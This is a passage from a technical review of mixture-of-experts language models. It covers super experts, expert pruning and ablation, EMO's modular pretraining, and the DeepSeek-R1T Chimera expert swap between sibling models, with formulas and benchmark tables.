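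The neuron counts give a rough idea of how many experts would have to be moved to transfer a whole subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts linked to one of Zhou and colleagues' groups make up 16% of each layer, or about 21 of 128, which comes to roughly 1,000 of the model's 6,144 experts over 48 layers. Moving all of them would transfer 83% of the neurons important to that group alone. But most of the neurons the group relies on also serve other domains, and many of those are in experts that would not be moved.

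## What happens when experts are removed

Removing an expert is the first step of any transplant, and it shows whether the model needs that expert. If the model breaks without it, the new expert has to do the same job, but if nothing changes, almost anything could replace it.

Removing three particular experts out of 6,144 stops Qwen3-30B-A3B from working properly, but the model can lose half of its experts and still write code almost as well as before if the right ones are removed.

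### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call these indispensable experts super experts. To find them, they ran sample text through a model and recorded the largest number that each expert's down matrix produced. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the three highest values were 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth was 64. An expert counts as a super expert if its value *a* satisfies

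$$a > P_{99.5} \quad \text{and} \quad a > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}$$

and if it belongs to one of the layers where extreme numbers first enter the residual stream. Here *P* is the value that only 0.5% of experts exceed. By this definition Mixtral 8x7B has one super expert, Qwen3-30B-A3B has three, and DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, has ten.

Su and colleagues then skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts. The scores are percentages. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems.

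| Model and test | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, average of nine tests | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of nine tests | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with long reasoning, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |

Removing super experts does the most damage when the model has to write a long answer. On nearly every MATH-500 problem, the models without them repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Next-word prediction declined much less. DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct next token about 64% of its former probability, on geometric average, while its scores on two mathematics competitions and a programming test fell to zero.

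The DeepSeek-R1 comparison is less fair than the others. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run for every token. A random choice among about 250 experts per layer would rarely include a shared one. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, and removing its super experts does nearly as much damage.

### How one expert can matter so much

Su and colleagues trace the damage to the first token of the text:

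1. In a few early layers, the router gives the first token an exceptionally high score for a super expert.
2. The expert's down matrix contains an extreme weight, so its output has an enormous number in one coordinate. That number enters the residual stream and stays there through almost all the later layers.
3. Before each attention step, the model divides the token's vector by a measure of its length. The enormous coordinate accounts for nearly all of that length, so everything else in the vector shrinks, and the token has almost nothing to pass on to other tokens.
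4. The vector still points in a direction that attracts attention. Later tokens therefore direct most of their attention to the first token and receive very little from it.

Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is useful because the attention weights of a head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) must sum to one, even when the head has nothing to contribute. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a token that passes on nothing adds only a tenth of its usual amount to the residual stream. Without the sink, that 90% falls on ordinary tokens and the head adds ten times as much. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the three experts cut the attention on the first token by about 90% in most layers.

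An expert can produce extreme outputs without being indispensable. Three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer also produce unusually large outputs, but the first token's attention sink forms long before that layer. Removing these three raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the super experts raised it to 59.86.

Most of a super expert's importance seems to come from a single weight, out of 4.7 million per expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Su and colleagues found one extreme weight in the down matrix of each of the model's three super experts, and removing just those three weights also made the model repeat itself. All three weights write to coordinate 940 of the residual stream. Dense models have similar weights in a single feed-forward layer, so the mechanism isn't specific to experts.

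This makes super experts a clear case of the axis problem. An expert from an unrelated model would write its enormous number to a different coordinate, where the recipient's attention layers wouldn't be trained to handle it. A swap between siblings is more likely to work, because Su and colleagues found the super experts in the same positions in base models and their fine-tuned versions. Swapping all the routed experts of DeepSeek-R1 would move five of its super experts but leave the five shared ones behind, so the swap depends on the siblings having their super experts in the same positions.

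Developers can also try to avoid the mechanism altogether. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), LongCat-Flash, another mixture-of-experts model, was trained with extra loss terms that suppress attention sinks and the extreme numbers behind them.

### Removing half of the experts

Most research on removing experts aims to save memory, because a model has to keep all its experts loaded even though each token uses only a few. Pruning deletes the experts that seem to matter least, along with their router rows. The router then selects from the rest.

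Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, rank experts by the average length of what each one adds to the residual stream:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{u \in X_j} g_j(u)\,\|E_j(u)\|$$

*X* is the set of sample tokens for which expert *j* runs, and *g* is its routing weight. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest *S* in each layer. Because *S* is an average over only the tokens in *X*, a rarely used expert can still rank high. Suppose one expert runs for 1,000 tokens and adds a vector of length 0.1 each time, while another runs for 20 tokens and adds a vector of length 2. If only one can be kept, REAP keeps the second, whereas a ranking by frequency would keep the first.

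The reasoning behind the formula concerns what replaces a deleted expert. When expert *j* is gone, the layer runs the next-best expert *i* with some weight *g′* no larger than *g*. The main part of the resulting error has an upper limit:

$$\|g_j E_j(u) - g'_i E_i(u)\| \;\le\; g_j\,\big(\|E_j(u)\| + \|E_i(u)\|\big)$$

Nobody knows in advance which expert will replace a deleted one for a given token, but deleting experts with a small *g*‖*E*‖ keeps the first term small. The limit doesn't show whether the two outputs point in similar directions or how errors add up across many layers.

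Lasby and colleagues pruned experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B with 160 experts per layer and Kimi-K2 with 384, and did no training afterwards. SWE-bench Verified, in the table, measures how well a model fixes real bugs in software projects.

| Model and test | Original | REAP, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | Least used 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, short coding tests | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
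| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, tool use | 69.0 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K2, short coding tests | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2, SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2, tool use | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

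Half of the experts are dispensable for code, but removing them causes considerable losses on other tasks. Kimi-K2 lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5 to 16.4, even though the sample text for the large models included tool calls.

The last column shows how much the ranking matters. The loss of super experts may explain part of the collapse. A super expert does its essential work on one token per text, so its usage frequency can look ordinary. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) lists several super experts that pruning by frequency deleted. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, attribute the failure of frequency pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the loss of a single super expert. REAP is less likely to delete a super expert, because one very large output raises the expert's average. If an expert adds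 a vector of length 700 at the first token and of length 1 at 127 others, its average is about 6.5, well above that of an ordinary expert.

*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out that REAP and most of its successors score each expert separately. Two experts that can stand in for each other may then both receive low scores and be removed, and the model loses a function that it would have kept if either had stayed. Such overlap also limits what removing experts one at a time can show, since a removal may be harmless only because another expert can fill in.

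Merging similar experts is the main alternative to deleting them, and researchers disagree about which works better. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging does unavoidable damage, because the router mixes two experts in proportions that vary from token to token, and one merged expert can only approximate a fixed mixture. REAM, a later merging method, often beat REAP in its developers' tests. But *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) notes that those tests calibrated REAP in a single pass. Sequential calibration would have accounted for the pruning in earlier layers, which might have narrowed the gap.

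### The sample text decides what survives

How experts rank depends on the text used to rank them. When Lasby and colleagues ranked experts on general web text instead of code, programming scores collapsed, and some of the compressed models scored zero because they no longer wrote coherently. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. It compares each layer's 64 busiest experts on encyclopedia text with the 64 busiest on code, in a model with 35 billion weights. The two sets share only 16% of their members, less than the 25% expected by chance, so experts that are rarely used on prose may be the ones that code depends on.

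The choice of test matters just as much. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from three smaller models and replaced each one with its average output. The models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their programming scores. A written solution can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires picking one of four answers. A transplant could therefore badly damage a model's ability to write long answers even if the model still passes a multiple-choice test.

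Using sample text from the right subject, the same researchers removed half of OLMoE's experts, and its GSM8K score fell from 45.5 to 44.3. They used no replacement outputs or training in this case, but they had to keep the surviving experts' weights on the scale used in OLMoE's training. OLMoE doesn't rescale the selected weights to sum to one, but pruning software often rescales them by treating the deleted experts as if they had never existed. This raises the weights of the remaining experts, the reverse of the effect in the earlier example of a fifth expert. The rescaling lowered scores by 0.8 to 8.5 points on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has the same convention.

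### Removing the experts of one subject

Pruning keeps the experts for a subject and discards the rest. The opposite experiment is to remove a subject's experts and test whether performance drops only on that subject, as it should if those experts form a separate part of the model.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) removed experts from Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion weights and 128 routed experts per layer. They used routing to choose a family of 16 experts for each of six subjects: mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Before removing any, they registered their predictions and two conditions. Removing a family had to hurt its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and the worst effect on any related subject could be at most a third as large as the effect on its own subject.

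Only the Arabic family of experts clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, a loss increase of 1.80, while the loss on English rose by 0.43. Most of the other families mattered to their own subject, but they either affected other subjects too much or passed on one measure and failed on another. The Spanish family, for example, passed on one collection of text but fell just short of a convincing result on a second, where removing it also hurt performance on Arabic.

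The experiment may understate how separable the experts are. Salomone and colleagues identify each expert by a single number (the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86), and they appear to have removed the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. But each layer numbers its experts separately, so expert 30 may respond to Arabic in one layer and to something unrelated in the next. Choosing the experts separately for each layer could have produced more cleanly separated families.

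Results in the same paper suggest that heavily shared experts are not always essential. Removing up to 32 of the experts that were busiest across subjects lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, by contrast, silencing a single busy expert had lowered the MMLU score below chance.

### Replacing weak experts before fine-tuning

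If half of the experts contribute little to a subject, a developer who wants a specialist model can put their slots to better use. Li and Liu (2026), in *UMoE*, do this with copies from the same model:

1. Score all experts with the REAP formula on 1,024 examples from the target subject, and delete the lower half in each layer.
2. Copy each surviving expert, along with its router row, into one of the empty slots.
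3. Add a little random noise to both the original and the copy, with a standard deviation 5% of that of the weights.
4. Fine-tune the whole model on the target subject.

The resulting model is the same size as before and takes the same amount of compute to run. With this method, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 46.4 on six mathematics competitions, up from 43.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 16.2 to 22.2. Adding noise only to the copies made the model worse than ordinary fine-tuning, because the router gradually stopped selecting them.

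Step 2 moves an expert with its router row into a slot that shares its axes, which are nearly the best conditions for a move. Even so, the model performed slightly worse until training began. One likely cause is that an expert and its copy receive almost the same score, so a layer that selects eight experts often selects four pairs of near-duplicates.

Li and Liu again deleted half of the experts, this time after fine-tuning. The ordinarily fine-tuned model's mathematics score fell from 37.9 to 37.7, although the deleted half had been receiving roughly 40% of the routing. The UMoE model's score fell from 43.0 to 38.0. Experts can therefore receive a large share of the routing without contributing much to the score, and fine-tuning can make spare slots useful.

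### Why swapping an unimportant expert proves little

Removing three random experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B did not change its benchmark scores. The scores could therefore stay the same even if an expert copied into one of those slots did nothing, so a transplant has to be compared with both an empty slot and a random expert.

Choosing an important expert helps, but it isn't enough to test a transfer between sibling models. Lasby and colleagues measured the distances between experts' weights in Qwen3-30B. Experts that merging methods had grouped together within a layer were much further apart than an expert and its fine-tuned version. A sibling's copy of an expert is therefore nearly the same as the original, and the recipient may keep working because little has changed. A super expert is a particularly misleading choice, since the sibling's version could pass the test by having one extreme weight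 in the right place.

A useful test would start with experts whose removal lowers a particular score. Evidence that a skill had moved would also require the recipient to score higher with the donor's experts than with its own on a task the donor does better.

### Training a model so that experts can go

Any modularity in the models discussed so far arose by accident. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) makes modularity a goal of pretraining. Others have pursued the same goal by training separate experts on subjects chosen in advance, but EMO needs no subject labels. Because the tokens of one document usually belong to one subject, EMO routes each token to experts from one limited pool shared by the whole document.

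Let *p*ₜ be the router's softmax probabilities for token *t* of a document with *T* tokens. In each layer, the pool *D* consists of the *d* experts with the highest average probability over the document:

$$D = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The layer sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Each token then selects its top *k* experts from what remains:

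$$\hat p_t(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in D} p_t(j)} & i \in D \\[2ex] 0 & i \notin D \end{cases} \qquad y_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{Top-}k(\hat p_t)} \hat p_t(i)\,E_i(u_t)$$

If four experts have average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over a document, a pool of two makes only experts 1 and 2 available. With *k* = 1, a token with probabilities 0.15, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.15 would normally go to expert 3. Under EMO's rule, its probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 for experts 1 and 2, so it goes to expert 1. A shared expert adds its output as usual.

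The rule changes what each expert has to learn. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing and found that a standard model's groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A mathematics text contains words from all of those groups, so the model needs nearly all its experts to process it. In EMO, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. A medical document can only use the experts in its own pool, so those experts have to handle its prepositions as well as its medical content.

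Load balancing works against this rule if the training software applies it in the usual way. Each group of processors normally computes the balancing loss on its own few documents. That pushes the tokens of a document to spread over many experts, which is the opposite of what the pool requires, and it made training unstable. EMO instead combines the traffic counts from all *n*ₚ groups of processors:

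$$L = n_r \sum_i F_i\, Q_i, \qquad F_i = \sum_m f_{i,m}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_m P_{i,m}$$

As in the earlier balancing loss, *f* is an expert's share of the tokens and *P* is its average probability, but both are now measured within processor group *m*. The number of routed experts is *n*ᵣ. A document about law can now use one set of experts and a document about cooking another, as long as the tokens are spread evenly across experts over the whole batch.

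The training procedure also varies the pool size *d*, drawing it at random for each document between *k* and the total number of routed experts. In a shorter trial run, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 with all 128. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

### What EMO keeps and what it gives up

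The main test compared EMO with a standard model of the same design. Both have 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer and eight experts active for each token. Both trained on 1 trillion tokens, plus 50 billion in a final phase. With all experts in place, EMO is slightly behind on four of five measures:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
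|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this as matching the standard model. The differences are small but mostly favor the standard model, so modularity probably reduces performance slightly.

The removal test divided MMLU into subjects, ranked the experts for each by average routing probability on a few examples (a single prompt with worked examples was enough), and kept only the top experts in each layer. EMO lost about 1 point with 25% of the experts and about 3 with 12.5%, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. A 15-point loss would leave the standard model at about 27 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model somewhat but didn't prevent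 the collapse.

These results don't contradict REAP's. Lasby and colleagues removed at most half of the experts, while EMO's test removed three quarters or more, and REAP's models were far larger.

The next table shows EMO's scores as the number of experts falls. The last column is for a standard model trained with EMO's rule only for the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Late switch, MMLU |
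|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The late switch made the model partly modular with about a twentieth of the training, which is encouraging for developers who already have a standard model. The GSM8K column is not very informative, because even the full model solves only one problem in eight.

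The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects. In a shorter run, EMO's small subsets did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasonably take this as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. The result also means a subset is only useful for a subject somebody can name and give examples of.

EMO also has a group of experts that runs for the first token of every document. This group resembles the super experts, but nobody has tested whether a subset of experts works without it.

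### Putting EMO's experts back

One preliminary experiment comes close to a transplant. Wang, Bhagia and Min extracted a 32-expert subset from EMO, fine-tuned it as a standalone model, and put its experts back into the original 128-expert model in place of the old ones. The combined model did better than the original but not as well as the fine-tuned subset alone. They report no scores and no comparison with random experts.

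The improvement suggests that a group of experts can be trained separately from the full model and keep part of what it learned when returned. The shortfall could arise because the returned experts compete for tokens with 96 others that weren't in the subset, or because any changes that fine-tuning made outside the experts may not have been transferred. The donor was also the easiest possible one, a fine-tuned piece of the recipient with the same axes and numbering.

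Wang, Bhagia and Min did not move experts between separately trained models, and no published follow-up seems to have done so by December 2026. EMO's training rule wouldn't remove the main obstacle to doing so. Two EMO models that started from different random weights might both develop a group of experts for medicine, but each group's inputs and outputs would still be expressed along its own model's axes.

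## Swapping all the routed experts between sibling models

The experts that Wang, Bhagia and Min put back into EMO came from a fine-tuned piece of the same model. The DeepSeek-R1T Chimera goes further by combining two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned separately. The Munich company TNG Technology Consulting released it in April 2025. The donor is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering. The recipient is DeepSeek-V3-0324, a March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 that answers more directly. The Chimera has R1's routed experts and takes everything else from V3-0324, including attention, the shared experts and the routers.

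The transplant is useful in the basic sense that the Chimera solves more competition mathematics problems than V3-0324 does with its own experts. The Chimera also generates about 40% fewer tokens than R1. But routed experts hold about 97% of the weights in these models, so one could just as well describe the Chimera as R1 with its other weights replaced by V3-0324's.

### The Assembly-of-Experts formula

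Klagges and colleagues built the Chimera with a method they call Assembly of Experts. It goes through the parents' files one tensor at a time, and either mixes the two versions of a tensor or keeps the recipient's. With V3-0324 as the recipient, the rule for tensor *l* is

$$W_l = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 W_l^{\text{V3}} + \lambda_2 W_l^{\text{R1}} & \text{if } l \in S \text{ and } d_l > \delta \\ W_l^{\text{V3}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d_l = \frac{\|W_l^{\text{V3}} - W_l^{\text{R1}}\|_F}{\sqrt{n_l}}$$

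where *n* is the number of weights in the tensor. A developer has three settings to choose:

- *S* is the set of tensors that may change. In a full merge it contains every tensor. In an expert merge it contains only the routed experts, without their routers.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of the two parents, which normally add up to 1. An R1 share (λ₂) of 0.5 gives a plain average, and an R1 share of 1 copies R1's tensor unchanged.
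- δ is a threshold for the difference *d* between the two versions. Tensors that differ by no more than δ keep V3-0324's values.

The difference *d* is the root mean square difference between corresponding weights in the two parents' versions of a tensor. If a tensor had four weights, and these differed by 0.001, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.003, *d* would be about 0.0022. Because the calculation divides by the number of weights, the same threshold can be used for large and small tensors.

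The R1T Chimera is an extreme case, with only the routed experts in *S*, an R1 share of 1 and no threshold. With these settings, the formula copies R1's experts without averaging, which makes the Chimera a transplant. TNG's descriptions don't quite agree on this, since its *Release of DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* (2025) mentions "a custom merge of R1's routed experts", which could mean something other than an exact copy. The weights of all three models are public, so anyone could check by comparing the files.

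The program visits each of the 91,991 tensors once and needs no sample text or gradients. TNG (2025) reported that this takes less than one hour of processor time.

### Where the parents differ

Before choosing thresholds, Klagges and colleagues measured *d* for every tensor. The routed experts of R1 and V3-0324 differ by fairly regular amounts throughout the model, with distinct patterns in the first and last layers. The shared experts' gate matrices are almost identical between the two models in the early layers but very different in the final ones. The attention tensors show a similar pattern.

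The thresholds, which the paper states as plain numbers (apparently in thousandths), roughly rank the tensor types by how much they differ. At 1.5, most attention and routed-expert tensors differ by more than the threshold. At 2.5, most shared-expert tensors fall below it. Above 2.5, the attention tensors fall below it too, leaving only the routed experts that changed most.

So the largest changes per weight were in routed experts. This is only a reason to suspect that they matter, since random drift during fine-tuning also makes two versions of a tensor differ.

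### Mixing the parents in different proportions

The Chimera is at one end of a series of models that Klagges and colleagues built with many different R1 shares, some by full merging and some by mixing only the routed experts. They tested most of these models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a language model grades. They call the average of the two results an intelligence score.

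None of the merged models was broken, though the paper's abstract limits this claim to "nearly every" model. The intelligence score generally rose smoothly with R1's share, but two other properties changed abruptly.

The length of the answers increased steeply when the parents' shares were about equal. This happened in both series, but the increase was smaller when only the routed experts were mixed. Visible reasoning also changed near that point. R1 encloses its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, which V3-0324 doesn't use. Klagges and colleagues started every answer with the opening marker and counted how often the model later wrote the closing one. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote it, and those with a smaller share generally didn't.

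A gradual change inside the model can produce an abrupt change in the output. Suppose that, at the point where the reasoning should end, the closing marker's score rises steadily from 2 to 8 as R1's share goes from 0 to 1, while the score of the most likely alternative falls steadily from 8 to 2. The scores are equal at a share of 0.5, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token would switch abruptly to the closing marker there.

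The switch came at about the same share of R1 in both series, even though the expert merges took attention, shared experts and routers entirely from V3-0324. That match is more informative than the sharpness of the switch. If R1's versions of those parts contributed much to the use of the marker, models that included them should have switched at a lower share. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the routed experts control a behaviour that distinguishes R1 from V3-0324. But the behaviour concerns format, and a model can close its reasoning properly and still get the answer wrong.

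### Leaving out the tensors that changed least

In another series, Klagges and colleagues kept the R1 share at 0.5 and raised the threshold, so that fewer tensors were averaged with R1's. The intelligence score held steady up to a threshold of about 3 and then declined, while the answers kept getting shorter as the threshold rose.

Just below 3, the merged models contained little or nothing of R1's attention and shared experts, yet the score had not dropped, which suggests that it doesn't depend on those parts of R1. The decline above 3 is weaker evidence that R1's routed experts are necessary, because by then only routed experts were left to exclude. Excluding all of them would leave plain V3-0324, so the score had to fall towards that of V3-0324 whichever type of tensor came last. A fairer test would have excluded the routed experts first and kept R1's attention.

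An R1 share of 0.5 is also just below the point where visible reasoning starts to appear. The models in the threshold series therefore mostly don't behave like R1, and the results may not carry over to a model with R1's experts at full strength.

### How close the Chimera comes to R1

Klagges and colleagues report that the finished Chimera has about the same intelligence as R1, based on AIME 2024, MT-Bench and BigCodeBench, a coding test. They acknowledge that these tests aren't fully comprehensive. Their intelligence score also averages AIME and MT-Bench, so if two models tie on MT-Bench, a 20-point gap on AIME shrinks to 10 points in the score.

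Newer tests show the original Chimera trailing R1 by more than TNG first reported. TNG published these figures in the Hugging Face model card for the Chimera's successor, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the fraction of the gap between V3-0324 and R1 that the Chimera closes.

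| Test | V3-0324 | R1T Chimera | R1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 75% |
| AIME 2025 | 49.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 43% |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 116% |
| Aider Polyglot | 44.9 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 49% |

The Chimera scores higher than V3-0324 on all four tests, but on two it closes less than half of the gap. AIME 2025 may be the more informative of the two mathematics tests, because TNG used AIME 2024 while developing the method.

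These tests are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 11.7-point difference between the Chimera and R1 on AIME 2025 is only three or four problems. TNG averaged ten runs of its own models, which reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't correct for the small selection of problems. On GPQA Diamond the parents differ by only about six questions, so the 116% means little. TNG also tested the Chimera itself but took most of the parents' scores from published results, and differences in the test setup could account for a few points.

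### Do R1's experts carry its reasoning?

Klagges and colleagues hypothesize that R1's routed experts play a central role in its reasoning, and that V3-0324's other parts can work with those experts without a substantial loss of performance.

The scores allow a rough check. Replacing V3-0324's experts with R1's adds 15.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.7 on AIME 2025. Replacing the remaining weights, which turns the Chimera into R1, adds another 5.1 and 11.7 points. So on AIME 2025, R1's other 17 billion weights added more than its 654 billion expert weights did. On Aider Polyglot, the two steps add almost the same amount, 3.5 and 3.6 points.

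The order of the steps could matter, since R1's attention may help only when R1's experts are present. Still, these figures fit a weaker version of the first hypothesis, in which the experts account for a good part of R1's advantage and the rest of the model for another part. On hard problems, the figures count against the second hypothesis, because using V3-0324's non-expert parts lowered the score by 11.7 points.

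The share of stored weights is a poor guide to what each parent contributes. R1 supplies 97% of the Chimera's stored weights, but only about 20 billion of the 37 billion that run for each token. It is therefore fair to describe the Chimera either as V3-0324 with new experts or as R1's experts in a new model. It is surprising that V3-0324 gained so much from the swap, and that R1's experts kept working after TNG replaced all the attention and every router around them.

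It is also unclear what R1's experts contributed. V3-0324 could already solve 59% of the AIME 2024 problems. The experts may have added mathematical skill, or mainly a tendency to reason at length, which would help V3-0324 use the skill it already had. The published tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the Chimera with V3-0324 while requiring both to write answers of the same length could help.

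The shorter answers also have two possible explanations. V3-0324's parts may make the reasoning more compact, which is how Klagges and colleagues describe it. Or the Chimera may stop too early on the hardest problems, which would explain why it falls further behind R1 on AIME 2025. In that case, the 40% saving would come with a loss of accuracy on hard problems that the original benchmarks mostly didn't show.

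### The swaps that nobody reported

Four further experiments would have tested the first hypothesis much more directly. Klagges and colleagues report none of them:

- The reverse swap puts V3-0324's experts into R1. If the reasoning is in R1's experts, this model should do about as well as V3-0324. If it does much better, a good deal of the reasoning is in attention, the shared experts or the routers.
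- A random subset would take, for example, a random half of R1's routed experts, or an equal number of weights from tensors of every type. If a random choice does as well as a deliberate one, the result says more about the quantity of R1's weights than about experts.
- Swapping the experts of a few layers, or single experts, would show whether the reasoning depends on particular experts or grows with the number moved.
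- Moving R1's routers along with its experts would change only another 106 million weights. It would show how much the Chimera loses to routing breakdown, which nobody has measured in it.

Each of these models would take less than an hour to build, so most of the effort would go into running a 671-billion-weight model on the tests. Without them, the Chimera is good evidence that a complete bank of experts can move between these two siblings, but it provides no evidence that a single expert can move alone.

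The Chimera can work because its parents share an ancestor, so V3-0324's routers send R1's experts roughly the same tokens that R1's own routers would. The working blends suggest that the parents are close to linearly mode connected, and the Chimera's success suggests that the parents' super experts are in the same positions. The shared ancestry doesn't explain how R1's reasoning is divided between the experts and the rest of the model.

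### Attention or feed-forward layers: evidence from dense siblings

Experiments on dense models have compared the two parts more directly. They support the first hypothesis in one family and contradict it in another.

The favourable evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, a dense model that Alibaba released in a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length, and an "Instruct" version, which doesn't. *GRIP* (Wu and Lin, 2026) mixed the two, varying the Thinking share in one type of layer while keeping everything else at an equal mix. Raising the share from 0 to 1 in the feed-forward layers increased average accuracy on five tests from 61% to as much as 78% and made answers 178% longer. Raising it in the attention layers left accuracy between 69% and 72% and made answers 26% longer.

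This is close to the missing comparison, because it varies both parts in the same way. It has two weaknesses as a test of the Chimera. Feed-forward layers hold most of the weights in such a model, so part of their larger effect may come from their size. The other layers also never came purely from one parent, so no model combined Thinking feed-forward layers with Instruct attention. As So and colleagues point out, they haven't tested mixture-of-experts models, where routers add a complication.

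The unfavourable evidence comes from exact copies. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the recipient. The donor was a version of the same model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. They moved one type of module at a time, in all layers, and tested the results on AIME 2024:

| Modules taken from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens per answer |
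|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Attention output matrices | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Attention query, key and value matrices | 0% | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0% | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model itself) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

Swapping the feed-forward layers is the dense-model counterpart of what TNG did. Here it broke the model, which repeated phrases about walking speeds when asked a question about a walk. The most successful swap was of the attention output matrix, which combines the results of the attention heads. It raised the score from 6.7% to 20.0%, but that is a difference of only four problems, and the same swap no longer helped at 7 billion weights. Swapping the feed-forward layers still did serious damage at that size.

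Shao and Wu conclude that the attention output matrices are mainly responsible for reasoning. Their stronger evidence is a training experiment on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Fine-tuning only those matrices, the normalisation weights, and the input and output vocabulary tables raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 36.7%. Fine-tuning all the weights gave the same AIME score but a higher score on GPQA Diamond (59.1% compared with 52.0%). So a model can learn a good deal of reasoning without any change to its feed-forward layers. But the experiment only shows that these weights can hold the skill when the others are frozen. R1's developers didn't restrict training in this way, so its reasoning may also depend on other weights.

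The failed swap suggests that TNG's result may not carry over to other sibling models, since these two were siblings with matching axes and swapping every feed-forward layer still broke the recipient. Shao and Wu suspect that their attention swap stopped helping in the larger model because the normalisation weights differed. Such differences could also hurt a moved feed-forward layer, because the normalisation weights rescale its input. But adding the donor's normalisation weights to the attention swap didn't help, so the cause remains uncertain. TNG's swap may have worked because the DeepSeek parents were more alike, or because mixture-of-experts models tolerate such swaps better, since the shared experts and any dense layers stay in place.

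### Merges of Qwen3 siblings

No published work seems to have repeated the expert-only swap in another model family by December 2026. The closest replication merges whole models. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B and, separately, those of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

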